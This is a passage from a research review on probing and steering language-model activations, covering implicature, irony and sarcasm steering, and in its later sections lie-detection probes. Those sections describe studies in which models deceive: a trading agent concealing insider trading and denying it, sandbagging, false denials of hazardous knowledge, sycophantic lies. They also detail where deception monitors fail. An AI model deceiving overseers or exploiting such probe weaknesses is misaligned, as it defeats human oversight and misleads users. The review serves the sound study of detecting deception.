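Indirect refusal is the feature closest to implicature. A Japanese speaker can decline an invitation with "chotto...", literally "a little...", and leave the listener to infer the rest. The probe scored 95% on this feature, but Braun regards the result as an artefact of the dataset, partly because the paired prompts also differ in content. Braun also mentions that the indirect replies are longer than the direct ones. This distorted a separate test of which reply the model preferred, but it can't explain the probe's score, because the probe reads the prompt before the reply begins.

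The probes failed on the other two features. They scored 48% on identifying a subject the speaker left out and 38% on verbs that depend on whether someone belongs to the speaker's group. The model's preferred reply still changed with the scenario in 77% and 79% of the pairs, respectively. Braun infers that the model works out these distinctions while writing, rather than storing them at the end of the prompt.

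That may be right, but 38% is suspiciously low, since a probe that found nothing should score about 50%. The cause may be the way Braun split the data, which balanced the labels but apparently didn't keep pairs together. The two prompts in a pair have nearly the same activations but opposite labels. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe will tend to give the test prompt its partner's label, which is always wrong. Keeping pairs together would show whether these distinctions are really unreadable.

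The figures for the model's preferences are doubtful too. On honorifics, the preferred reply reportedly changed with the scenario in 93% of pairs. In each of those pairs, the model must have been right about both scenarios or wrong about both, so its accuracy on the two scenarios could differ by at most 7 points, but Braun reports accuracies of 55% and 34%, a gap of 21 points.

Braun describes a steering method but had not yet tested it. In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered politeness, mainly in GPT-2 small, by amplifying sparse-autoencoder features. At the same weak setting, steering sentiment raised the share of positive continuations after negative prompts from 0% to 36%, while steering politeness raised the share of polite continuations after impolite prompts only from 5% to 10%. Stronger steering raised these shares to 99% and 27%. The two experiments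 used different datasets and judges, so they don't show that politeness is inherently harder to steer.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also treats impoliteness as a trait of the model, defining it as rude, dismissive or brusque behaviour. A model could have a good direction for its own politeness and still fail to recognise that "It's cold in here" is a polite request to close the window.

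### Implicature and indirect requests

There is little direct evidence on implicature, because most studies test models' answers and do not read their activations. *DRInQ* (2026), for example, varies the context of questions that convey something indirectly, and finds that models sometimes choose harsher interpretations than people do. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) uses language models as components in simulations of how people work out implicatures. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), indirect phrasing made email agents less successful in all six combinations of model and system tested.

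Such results are weak evidence of whether a probe could read the implied meaning. Qwen2.5-3B gave unwanted feedback even though its activations contained the sender's intent, so a bad reply doesn't show that the information is missing. A model may also reply well when the information isn't linearly readable at a given token, because it could compute it later or represent it in some other way.

An older study, Cho and Kim's *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024), does look at activations. It examined how "some" tends to imply "not all". "Some students passed the exam" would be true if every student had passed, but it usually conveys that some failed. For each of 198 sentences beginning with "some", Cho and Kim compared the model's representation of the sentence with its representations of a "not all" version and a "possibly all" version. The original was more similar to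 the "not all" version for 170 of the sentences in BERT and 145 in GPT-2.

Cho and Kim conclude that both models interpret "some" as "not all". But the two versions differ in wording, and a sentence with "possibly" might be less similar to the original simply because it expresses uncertainty. The study used no probe, and this experiment didn't vary the context, so it can't show that the models inferred anything about a speaker.

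Cho and Kim's second experiment came closer to a controlled test. The answer "Some information should be secret" implies "not all" when it follows "Should all information be secret?", but not necessarily when it follows "Should any information be secret?" The final sentence is identical in both cases, as in Kwon's design. However, Cho and Kim measured only how unexpected the answer was, not whether the activations contain the implicature. The answer was slightly more unexpected after the "all" question for GPT-2, but there was no difference for BERT. Cho and Kim attribute GPT-2's result to the difficulty of working out the implicature, but "some" may be a less common answer to a question about "all".

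Probing the activations in these pairs would not settle the matter either, because a probe could succeed by detecting "all" or "any" in the question. Researchers would need to use many differently worded questions, only some of which make "not all" relevant, and test the probe on wordings it had not seen. No published study appears to have done this for scalar implicature or indirect requests.

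## Steering: can a direction make a model ironic?

Steering can make a language model write more ironically, but the effect varies widely with the model and with how researchers find the direction. In Qwen3-32B, one irony direction raised the share of ironic continuations in English from 0.6% to 31%, while most irony directions in smaller models added only a few percentage points. Sarcasm rose even less, though the experiments offered few occasions for it.

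Unlike a probe score, steering can show that a direction affects what a model writes. But steering can fail for several reasons. The direction may mostly encode something else that distinguishes the example texts, such as their topic or style. Researchers may have added a good direction at the wrong layer, or too weakly to change the output. Or the prompt may give the model no opportunity for the behaviour, as when it has to continue a plain description of a plane taking off.

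Irony is harder to steer because a direction that makes wording more positive will produce sarcasm about a deleted database but sincere praise for a repair. To produce irony in both cases, the direction has to act on the mismatch between wording and situation, and later layers have to use that information to choose words that clash. A steering experiment therefore also tests whether the model has a usable representation of the mismatch.

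### Figurative language in six languages

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct towards metaphor, simile, idiom, irony and sarcasm. They worked in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German, although suitable data existed for sarcasm in only four of these languages and for simile in only two.

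For each language and category, the researchers took up to 500 figurative sentences and an equal number of literal image captions. They used the difference between the two groups' means at the last token as the steering direction, scaled to a fixed length. They then had each model continue 500 literal sentences, adding this direction at every token of the prompt, which never asked for figurative language.

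Another language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech. On labelled English examples, its F1 score was 0.90 for metaphor, 0.95 for irony and nearly 1.00 for sarcasm. Its lowest score in any language was 0.76, for Bengali metaphor. But this check only required it to tell figurative examples from literal ones, which is easier than telling sarcasm from hostility or forced cheerfulness in a model's output.

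| Category | Combinations of model and language with a significant gain | Average gain, in points | Average gain with a direction from another language | Qwen3-8B in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 23 of 24 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 35.2% to 69.8% |
| Simile | 7 of 8 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 3.6% to 22.6% |
| Idiom | 21 of 24 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.2% to 19.4% |
| Irony | 15 of 24 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 0.2% to 2.8% |
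| Sarcasm | 8 of 16 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4% to 1.8% |

Random directions of the same length barely changed the rates. Averaged over categories, the learned directions outperformed the random ones in every model and language. That average is weak evidence about sarcasm, however, because metaphor contributes so much to it. Steering also lowered the continuations' average coherence score by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

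Liu and colleagues conclude that steering is better at triggering comparisons between meanings than at producing effects that depend on context. Sarcasm and metaphor fit this conclusion, but irony gained nearly as much as idiom. An idiom's conventional meaning doesn't depend on what the speaker believes, so the modest gain for idiom must have some other cause, which could also apply to irony.

### Why sarcasm stayed rare

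Measuring steering by gains in percentage points makes it look more effective for categories that are already common. In the formula that Park and colleagues analysed, adding a vector at a model's last layer changes the log-odds between two words by a fixed amount, regardless of the starting odds. If something similar holds for whole continuations, steering strong enough to double the rate of a common behaviour will add few percentage points to a rare one. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised English metaphor from 35.2% to 69.8%, which multiplies the odds by 4.3. The same multiplication would raise sarcasm from 0.4% to 1.7%, and steering actually raised it to 1.8%.

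On this scale, the large gap between metaphor and the pragmatic categories disappears in English. In three of the four models, the odds of irony and sarcasm each rose at least as much as those of metaphor. In the fourth, Ministral, sarcasm became slightly rarer.

The odds for rare categories are very uncertain, though. In Qwen3-8B, sarcasm rose from 2 continuations out of 500 to 9, so a few errors by the judge could change the ratio a lot. The judge wasn't entirely consistent either. In English continuations from the unsteered Ministral model, it found sarcasm more often (5.2%) than irony (3.8%), although its definition of irony included sarcastic praise.

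The prompts probably held sarcasm back as well. A writer can add a metaphor to almost any description, but sarcasm needs something to criticise. One of the literal captions describes a plane taking off in front of the ocean, and the model would have to invent a problem before it could continue sarcastically. The judge was also instructed to answer yes only if the text gave clear evidence, so it would have missed much deadpan sarcasm. Prompts about cancelled flights and broken phones would be a fairer test, especially alongside prompts about good news, where a real irony direction should produce mock complaints instead of mock praise.

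The choice of layer may have put sarcasm at a further disadvantage. Liu and colleagues tried three depths in each model and kept the one with the highest rate of the intended figures, averaged over all categories. Metaphor had by far the highest rates, so it probably influenced this choice most. They also used the same steering strength for every category. The layer can matter a lot. In Kwon's experiments on sender intent, the same method failed at one layer and succeeded a few layers later.

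### What the irony directions contain

An image caption describes a scene in the third person, whereas in one of the sarcastic English examples a speaker claims to be really happy about losing a day, and then a sick day, to the DMV. Subtracting the average activation for captions from the average for sarcastic remarks gives a direction that includes sarcasm but probably also first-person speech, strong opinions and complaints. Adding that direction to a model's activations could make the model more opinionated without making it sarcastic.

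Liu and colleagues checked this in Qwen3-8B and Llama by replacing the captions with literal sentences from the same source as the figurative ones. They tested the new directions on 100 Wikipedia sentences in each language. With the matched literal sentences, the average gain over all categories hardly changed in Llama (from 2.4 points to 2.6) and rose slightly in Qwen3-8B (from 4.0 to 5.3). They conclude that the positive effects don't depend on the captions.

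That is true of the averages, but not of the ranking of categories:

| Average gain, in points | Qwen3-8B, captions | Qwen3-8B, matched sentences | Llama, captions | Llama, matched sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 5.8 | −1.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Idiom | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Irony | 2.3 | 13.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sarcasm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

When the directions came from matched sentences, irony became the easiest category to steer in Qwen3-8B, with gains of 20 to 29 points in Chinese, Spanish and Bengali, though only 3 in English. Metaphor became the hardest, because its new directions lowered the rate by 26 points in Spanish and 27 in German. In Llama, metaphor stayed well ahead of irony. At least in Qwen3-8B, then, the low rates for irony in the main experiment partly reflect poor directions and can't be a general limit on what steering can do.

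Better-matched examples didn't help with sarcasm. In both models, no direction added more than one sarcastic continuation per hundred in any language. The models may lack a usable sarcasm direction, but the prompts could also explain the result, since an encyclopedia sentence is even less likely than a caption to lead into a sarcastic remark.

Liu and colleagues also improved the directions by replacing each language's own direction with the average of those from all the other languages. In Qwen3-32B, the English irony direction had raised the rate from 0.6% to 11.0%, and the average of the other five languages' directions raised it to 31.4%. Averaging probably helped by cancelling what was peculiar to each dataset, as it did with the sentiment differences that Du and colleagues measured. When Liu and colleagues instead removed the part of the English direction that it shared with the others,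 the rate fell to 0.2%.

Nearly all of the English direction's effect thus came from something that irony in different languages has in common. This is good evidence for a shared direction. But because every language's direction contrasted irony with captions, the common part may also include a general shift from description to opinion, which the judge might sometimes mistake for irony.

Averaging did not always help. In the same model, it also raised the rate of irony in Spanish and Italian, but it cut the rate in Bengali from 24.4% to 5.6%. It made little difference to irony in Qwen3-8B and Llama. For English sarcasm in Qwen3-32B, the rate was 3.0% with the averaged direction and 7.8% with the English one.

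### Steering sentiment and toxicity

Free-text experiments on surface concepts also give mixed results. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They computed difference-of-means directions from 100 pairs of texts for each property. A language model had written the two texts in each pair to differ mainly in that property. A strength of 1 means adding the direction once, and −1 means subtracting it once.

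The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, gave these average scores on news summaries:

| | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the effect of asking for an optimistic or a toxic summary without steering. Sentiment changed smoothly with steering strength, and at strength 2 steering worked much better than an instruction. In larger models, instructions and steering were about equally effective.

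Stronger sentiment steering made summaries less accurate because it could change the facts as well as the tone. At strength 1.5, the small Llama model produced a summary in which people praised the airline Finnair for reassuring passengers after the MH17 disaster. Without steering, its summary of the same article described criticism of Finnair for its claims about flying over Ukraine. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, standard measures of summary quality stayed fairly stable up to strength 1.5 and then declined.

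Toxicity was much harder to induce. The 8-billion-parameter model produced toxic summaries only at strengths of about 2 or more, when the text was already breaking down into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid toxic output. The task may also have contributed, since news summaries rarely contain insults. Toxicity is a surface concept that probes can read well, but it was about as resistant to steering as sarcasm was in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

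Steering had a much larger effect when the prompt also asked for the target quality. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, moderate steering greatly increased toxicity, but only when the prompt requested toxic language. In Gemma 3 12B, steering at strength 0.5 with a matching instruction shifted sentiment as much as steering at strength 1.5 without one. Combining the sarcasm directions with a mild request for sarcasm would help show whether the directions are poor or the prompts were unsuited to sarcasm.

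No published experiment appears to steer sentiment and sarcasm with the same method and prompts and then compare the resulting text. Gao and colleagues steered towards both, but for sarcasm they checked only that the probe's own score had changed. The figures from Braun and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues aren't comparable either, because one study reports an average sentiment score and the other a count of sarcastic continuations. Almost any summary can become slightly more positive, which raises the average, but the count rises only when a whole sarcastic remark appears.

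Some evidence also suggests that surface concepts are not always easier to steer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that steering succeeded less often for low-level concepts, such as emoji use and punctuation style, than for more abstract ones, across both models and both steering methods studied. Emoji use and punctuation style are clearly surface features, though they are rather different from sentiment.

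### Does separability predict steerability?

Probe scores could stand in for the missing comparison if concepts that are easy to read were also easy to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which found that steering works better when paired differences point the same way, also tested whether the two go together. It used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and measured how well the activations for the two answers separated along the difference of means. The separation is given as d′, the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical standard deviation. If the scores are bell-shaped, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

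Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer in Llama-2-7B-chat, and steering made the intended answer less likely on fewer of their questions. Overall, steering backfired in this way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

A trained probe is less informative. For a behaviour that was hard to steer, the two groups overlapped a lot along the difference of means, but a logistic regression or Fisher discriminant still separated them almost completely. This is only weak evidence that a probe can read a concept that steering can't change, because the separation in the thesis was measured on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, not on held-out examples.

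Even for better-tested probes, detection scores near the maximum can also be a poor guide to how well steering works. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) compares models in which empathy probes were almost perfect. The probe for a Qwen model had an AUROC of 1.0, but steering succeeded only 65% of the time. For Dolphin, the AUROC was 0.996 and steering towards empathy succeeded 94% of the time. In one scenario, two layers of Qwen were equally good for detection, but steering succeeded 75% of the time at one and 58% at the other.

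*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites several studies in which separability predicted steering success, whereas *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) cites one in which it did not always do so. The findings may differ partly because researchers measure separability along different directions. Steering usually adds the difference of means, so separability along another direction is less relevant. Even the difference of means isn't always the best choice. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that a direction between it and their best probe steered 27% to 56% more strongly, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when they matched the texts used for probing and steering.

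*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how accessible a concept is through the layer that turns activations into word probabilities. Across five models, this measure's correlation with the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering had no effect on them. Irony could easily be one of these. A sentiment direction can work by making words such as "superb" more likely, but few words are ironic in themselves, so an irony direction has to work through the later layers' effect on what the model says.

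The best direction may also vary with the situation, in which case no single vector would be adequate. *Curveball Steering* (2026) maps this variation for eight concepts in a small Llama model. Distinct clusters of local directions tended to be clearer for behaviours such as power-seeking than for linguistic traits such as humour and rudeness. The study didn't include irony, but irony is closer to the linguistic traits, so the result is mildly encouraging for steering it with a single vector.

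In Gao and colleagues' difference-of-means probes, sarcasm trailed sentiment clearly in small models but hardly at all in large ones. If separation along the difference-of-means direction matters for steering, sarcasm should be especially hard to steer in small models. Liu and colleagues' results fit this prediction. The average gain for sarcasm was 4.8 points in Qwen3-32B and 1.3 to 2.7 points in the three smaller models. For irony, it was 15.6 points in Qwen3-32B and 1.1 to 4.3 points in the smaller models. Metaphor, however, gained more in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-32B. Size may not be the reason for these differences, because the comparison includes only one large model, and Liu and colleagues steered it at a relatively later layer than Qwen3-8B.

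## Lies: high scores within a dataset, weak transfer between kinds of lie

Researchers have tested linear probes much more thoroughly on lying than on irony. A probe often separates a model's lies from its honest answers very well when both resemble its training examples. On a different kind of lie, it may do no better than guessing, or it may score the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A new probe trained on that kind of lie can usually separate the two, so the activations in those cases still contain the difference.

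### Falsehood, belief and intent

Probes called "lie detectors" can have three different targets: whether a statement is false, whether the model believes it is false, and whether the model means to mislead. Suppose a model tells a traveller that her train leaves at noon. If the timetable changed after the model's training, the statement is false but the model believes it. If the model has just read the new timetable, it probably believes the statement is false. Even then, it may not mean to mislead her, because she may have asked it to play a confused station clerk.

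A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false, as Mary did when she told John that Valentino had been ill. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) challenges the assumption, common in this research, that lying and deception coincide.

Falsehood is easiest to label, because researchers can check a statement against the facts. To label belief, they usually ask the model the same question in a neutral setting. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) treated an answer given under pressure as a possible lie if it contradicted the neutral one. A review by GPT-5 then changed about a quarter of the labels, so a contradiction alone is not a reliable sign of lying.

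Role-play makes it harder to define what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it says that the Earth is flat. They chose this definition because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it, but the definition ignores intent.

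Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. Hopkins and colleagues repeat an argument that some apparent deception is a reflex. A stick insect causes false beliefs in observers without planning to, and a model that is unsure of an answer may similarly adopt the user's opinion.

### Truth directions and negation

The early probes targeted truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that Burns and colleagues showed that true and false statements separate in a model's activations without labelled examples. Using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", Marks and Tegmark then found truth directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures. But probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, as Herrmann and Levinstein had shown.

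Bürger and colleagues explained this failure with two directions. One tracks whether the sentence is true as written, and the other in effect tracks whether it would be true with any "not" removed. The two always agree on affirmative sentences, so training a probe only on those can't separate them.

Poulis and colleagues measured both directions across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the direction that ignores "not" accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the direction for the whole sentence about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so it ranked almost every false sentence above almost every true one. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions each accounted for about 33%. After that, the whole-sentence direction accounted for the larger share, and by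 the middle layers the probe worked on negated sentences too.

The earlier formula for belief probes, (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), predicts this pattern if ν is the ratio of the two variances and the directions are perpendicular. At layer 7, ν is 3.8, so the best directions for affirmative and negated sentences have a cosine of about −0.6. At layer 12, ν is 1 and the cosine is 0.

These results are the clearest support so far for the prediction that a mismatch becomes readable in later layers than the two things that don't match. Negation poses a similar problem to lying, and the model represented whether the unnegated statement was true several layers before it combined that with "not". Testing within a dataset hides this delay, because a probe fitted only to negated sentences can detect whether the unnegated statement is true and reverse the answer.

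### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested whether probes could detect Llama-3.3-70B deceiving people for a purpose. One of their training sets, which von Klinski and colleagues describe, contained true scientific facts, each shown once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be dishonest. A logistic regression was trained to tell the two versions apart from the activations at every token of the fact except the last five.

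The probe learned how activations change when someone has told the model to be dishonest. It could not learn to detect falsehood, because the fact was the same both times. Another training set used short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

The tests were more realistic. In one, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report honestly that it used inside information. In a follow-up, it has already hidden this, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none. Another test covered sandbagging, in which the model follows instructions to underperform on some tasks. AUROC on the test sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Transferring from a list of science facts to a trader's cover-up is hard, so these results made deception look about as readable as sentiment.

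Later tests suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instructions. von Klinski and colleagues had the same model answer factual questions as characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, then compared these false answers with its true answers as an ordinary assistant. The probe trained on science facts scored 0.86, and the probe trained on role-play scenarios scored 0.94. But the true and false answers also followed different system prompts, which tell the model what role to play. When the researchers put both answers after the same character's prompt, the science-facts probe fell to 0.44 and the role-play probe to 0.82.

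A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch most lies. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a cut-off that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a cut-off that allowed them on 1%. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed a record of a Gemini agent's actions. It had no access to the Gemini agent's beliefs, so a probe can reach this AUROC from the record alone.

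In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested how the readability of deception varies with model size. They had six models write arguments for the right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then probed the last token of each argument. The probes did no better than guessing in 1.5-billion-parameter models. Their accuracy was 70% to 80% in ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and over 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained for step-by-step reasoning. This is weak evidence that reasoning training makes deception more readable, because the study included only one larger reasoning model.

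The probes' failure in small models may have little to do with lying, because a model that doesn't know the right answer has no belief for its argument to contradict. Even the larger models argued for wrong answers because the researchers asked them to, and Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture true deception. The probes may have detected weak or contrived reasoning instead.

The researchers counted the directions that encode deception by fitting a probe, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating the process with a new probe until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter model and the larger reasoning model.

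These counts depend heavily on the method of removal, so they don't mean that a model has 100 separate representations of deception. A logistic regression usually finds a direction other than the difference of means, so removing that direction leaves part of the gap between the two classes' averages for the next probe to use. In the earlier example of two classes whose averages differ by (2, 1), removing the Fisher discriminant's direction leaves about three quarters of the gap. Removing the difference of means instead would close the gap in one round, and a logistic regression fitted to the resulting data would find nothing to use.

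### From one kind of lie to another

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a benchmark for comparing detectors on several kinds of lie. It takes its lies from open-weight models and groups them by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026, *Beyond Liars' Bench*). Existing detectors often failed when applied to a different kind of lie, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

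Moustafa and colleagues tested new probes on four parts of the benchmark, using activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B a fifth and two thirds of the way through its layers. The training data included fabrications from DolusChat, a collection of honest and dishonest chatbot replies. These are the AUROCs:

| What the model lies about | Logistic, shallower layer | Logistic, deeper layer | Quadratic, deeper layer | Fitted within the dataset, deeper layer |
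|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, a secret it has to keep | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With an AUROC of 0.13, the probe gives an honest answer a higher deception score than a lie 87% of the time. Reversing the probe would raise its AUROC to 0.87, higher than the original probe's AUROC on any of the four datasets, but it would also lower the AUROC for lies about the model itself from 0.84 to 0.16. Anyone using the probe as a monitor would therefore need to know the kind of lie in advance to interpret its scores. The 0.13 is unlikely to be due to chance, since Kretschmar and colleagues had obtained 0.12 on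 the same kind of lie with a similar probe for Llama 3.3 70B.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the internal representation of a fabrication is the inverse of the representation of a denial of hazardous knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the probe learned to associate misbehaviour with deception. A model that falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous sounds like a well-behaved assistant refusing a bad request, whereas the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge. Such a probe would rank the admission as more deceptive without detecting whether either answer matches what the model believes.

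The scores in the last column are a generous upper bound. The researchers asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", supplied the answer "No", and fitted a probe to the activations at the end of the exchange, training on half of each dataset and testing on the other half. Such a probe can use anything that distinguishes the lies in that dataset, including stock phrases of refusal. Comparing this column with the others also mixes two differences, because the other probes were applied to the model's reply itself and were trained on different data.

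Another of their probes helps separate these two changes. It used activations from after the same follow-up question but was trained on other kinds of lie. At the deeper layer, its AUROCs on the four datasets were 0.55, 0.29, 0.44 and 0.12. Most of the gap therefore comes from the data used to fit the probe, since the follow-up question alone did not make the lies readable.

Quadratic probes did worse than logistic regression on three of the four datasets at the deeper layer. A quadratic probe can compute a mismatch between belief and assertion even if the model has not stored it, but the probe can learn to do this only if both vary in its training data. Training only on fabrications gives a probe little basis for classifying the denial of a truth as a lie.

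Sparse autoencoder features did not help either. In Gemma-2-27B, logistic probes scored 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 on the four datasets with ordinary activations, and 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 with these features.

Moustafa and colleagues also expected outright fabrications to be easier to separate than omissions or exaggerations. They trained logistic probes on each type separately and found no consistent order. At the shallower layer, training on omissions gave the best average across the four datasets, mainly because it worked well on denials of hazardous knowledge. At the deeper layer, training on exaggerations gave the best average, although training on omissions did best on both datasets about hazardous topics. Training on all three types together was never best for any dataset.

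This experiment varied only the lies used to train the probes, so it doesn't show whether omissions are harder to detect than fabrications. The study reports no significance tests, and with so many combinations of layer, dataset and training type, some of the changes in order could be due to chance.

### Missing information, several directions or narrow data

Transfer could fail because the activations lack the necessary information, because the model encodes different kinds of lie along different directions, or because the training data are too narrow to reveal a direction the lies share.

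In Mistral, probes fitted within each dataset scored 0.82 to 1.00, so missing information can't be the main explanation for the weak transfer. It may matter more in Gemma-2-27B, where they scored only 0.61 to 0.92. Hopkins and colleagues describe a case where it could be the main explanation. A model picks a wrong answer because a star marks it, then gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the star's effect on the answer, the model is making up a reason without hiding anything, and there may be no lie to detect.

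In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether transfer was weak because information was missing. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.87 when the trader had to confirm its innocence, 0.71 on the trader's report and 0.61 on sandbagging. They then kept only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most, and used these to fit new probes to each test set. The new probes scored 0.87 to 0.95, so the information was available and the original probe had weighted it badly.

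The probe transferred well when it used only a small part of the activation. Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from each test set to choose among the 100 directions, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-playing alone. With an average of 8 to 15 directions, AUROC rose to 0.93 on the trader's report and 0.83 on sandbagging. This method would not work for a monitor in real use, because there would be no labelled examples of a new kind of lie.

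They also tried choosing directions without such labels. They had a language model describe the contrast between the role-playing examples at the two ends of each direction and rate how likely that contrast was to be useful elsewhere. A probe using only the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.88 on the trader's report but only 0.66 on sandbagging. One highly rated direction contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and another responds to hedged, defensive wording. Honest people also deny things and hedge, so a probe that transfers from one cover-up to another could be detecting evasiveness rather than a mismatch between belief and assertion.

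The lists of chosen directions give some support to the idea that different lies use different directions. No direction appears on all three lists, and the two insider-trading lists have none in common. But several sets of directions may work about equally well, so the search could pick different ones even if the lies share a direction.

Some failures clearly result from narrow training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on ordinary test data, but their scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. After Kumar added other styles to the training data, the probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen.

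Kumar also rejects the hypothesis that deception lies along a single direction, partly because probes limited to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But an ordinary linear probe also reads a single direction, and those probes scored at least 0.998, so the low scores show only that the analysis used a poor dimension. Kumar's probes also failed to transfer between kinds of deception, even after allowing for differences in the best layer, which is better evidence for several directions.

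Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that general and specific directions coexist. They probed Llama-3.3-70B for truth in definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and for several kinds of lie. Probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets about matched the best individual probe on each.

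One of those datasets reverses the usual labels. Its prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. The traditional definition would not call these lies, so a truth probe that misses them has not really failed. The joint probe's success still shows that the activations must contain something that depends on the combination of truth and prompt, in addition to each separately. The probe has to favour true statements in the ordinary datasets and false ones after this prompt, which no weighted sum of truth and prompt can do. A linear probe would need the same kind of combined feature to read lying in general.

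The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they will transfer, as the conflicting rhetorical-question directions also showed. Across pairs of datasets, the ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary accounted for 98%. This version is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The 98% is less surprising than it sounds because each dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, so a probe whose scores closely match that probe's will also closely match the labels.

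A direction that works on every dataset may still be a blend of more specific ones. Ying and colleagues found that, in a smaller Llama model, steering with specific directions raised the odds of correct answers over incorrect ones by about 5% on average, while steering with the general direction lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that the model may use only the specific directions. But the effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions, which favours directions from factual datasets.

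Training a model to be an assistant seems to make its internal representations of some kinds of lie less similar. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before this training and 0.62 afterwards. A detector developed on one version of a model may therefore need testing again on the next.

More training data doesn't help if it still contains a misleading pattern. von Klinski and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer that disobeyed the instruction, "(13)", with a wrong answer that obeyed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to pick out the obedient answer as the true one. The probe with the most training data, almost 130,000 replies, had the lowest score.

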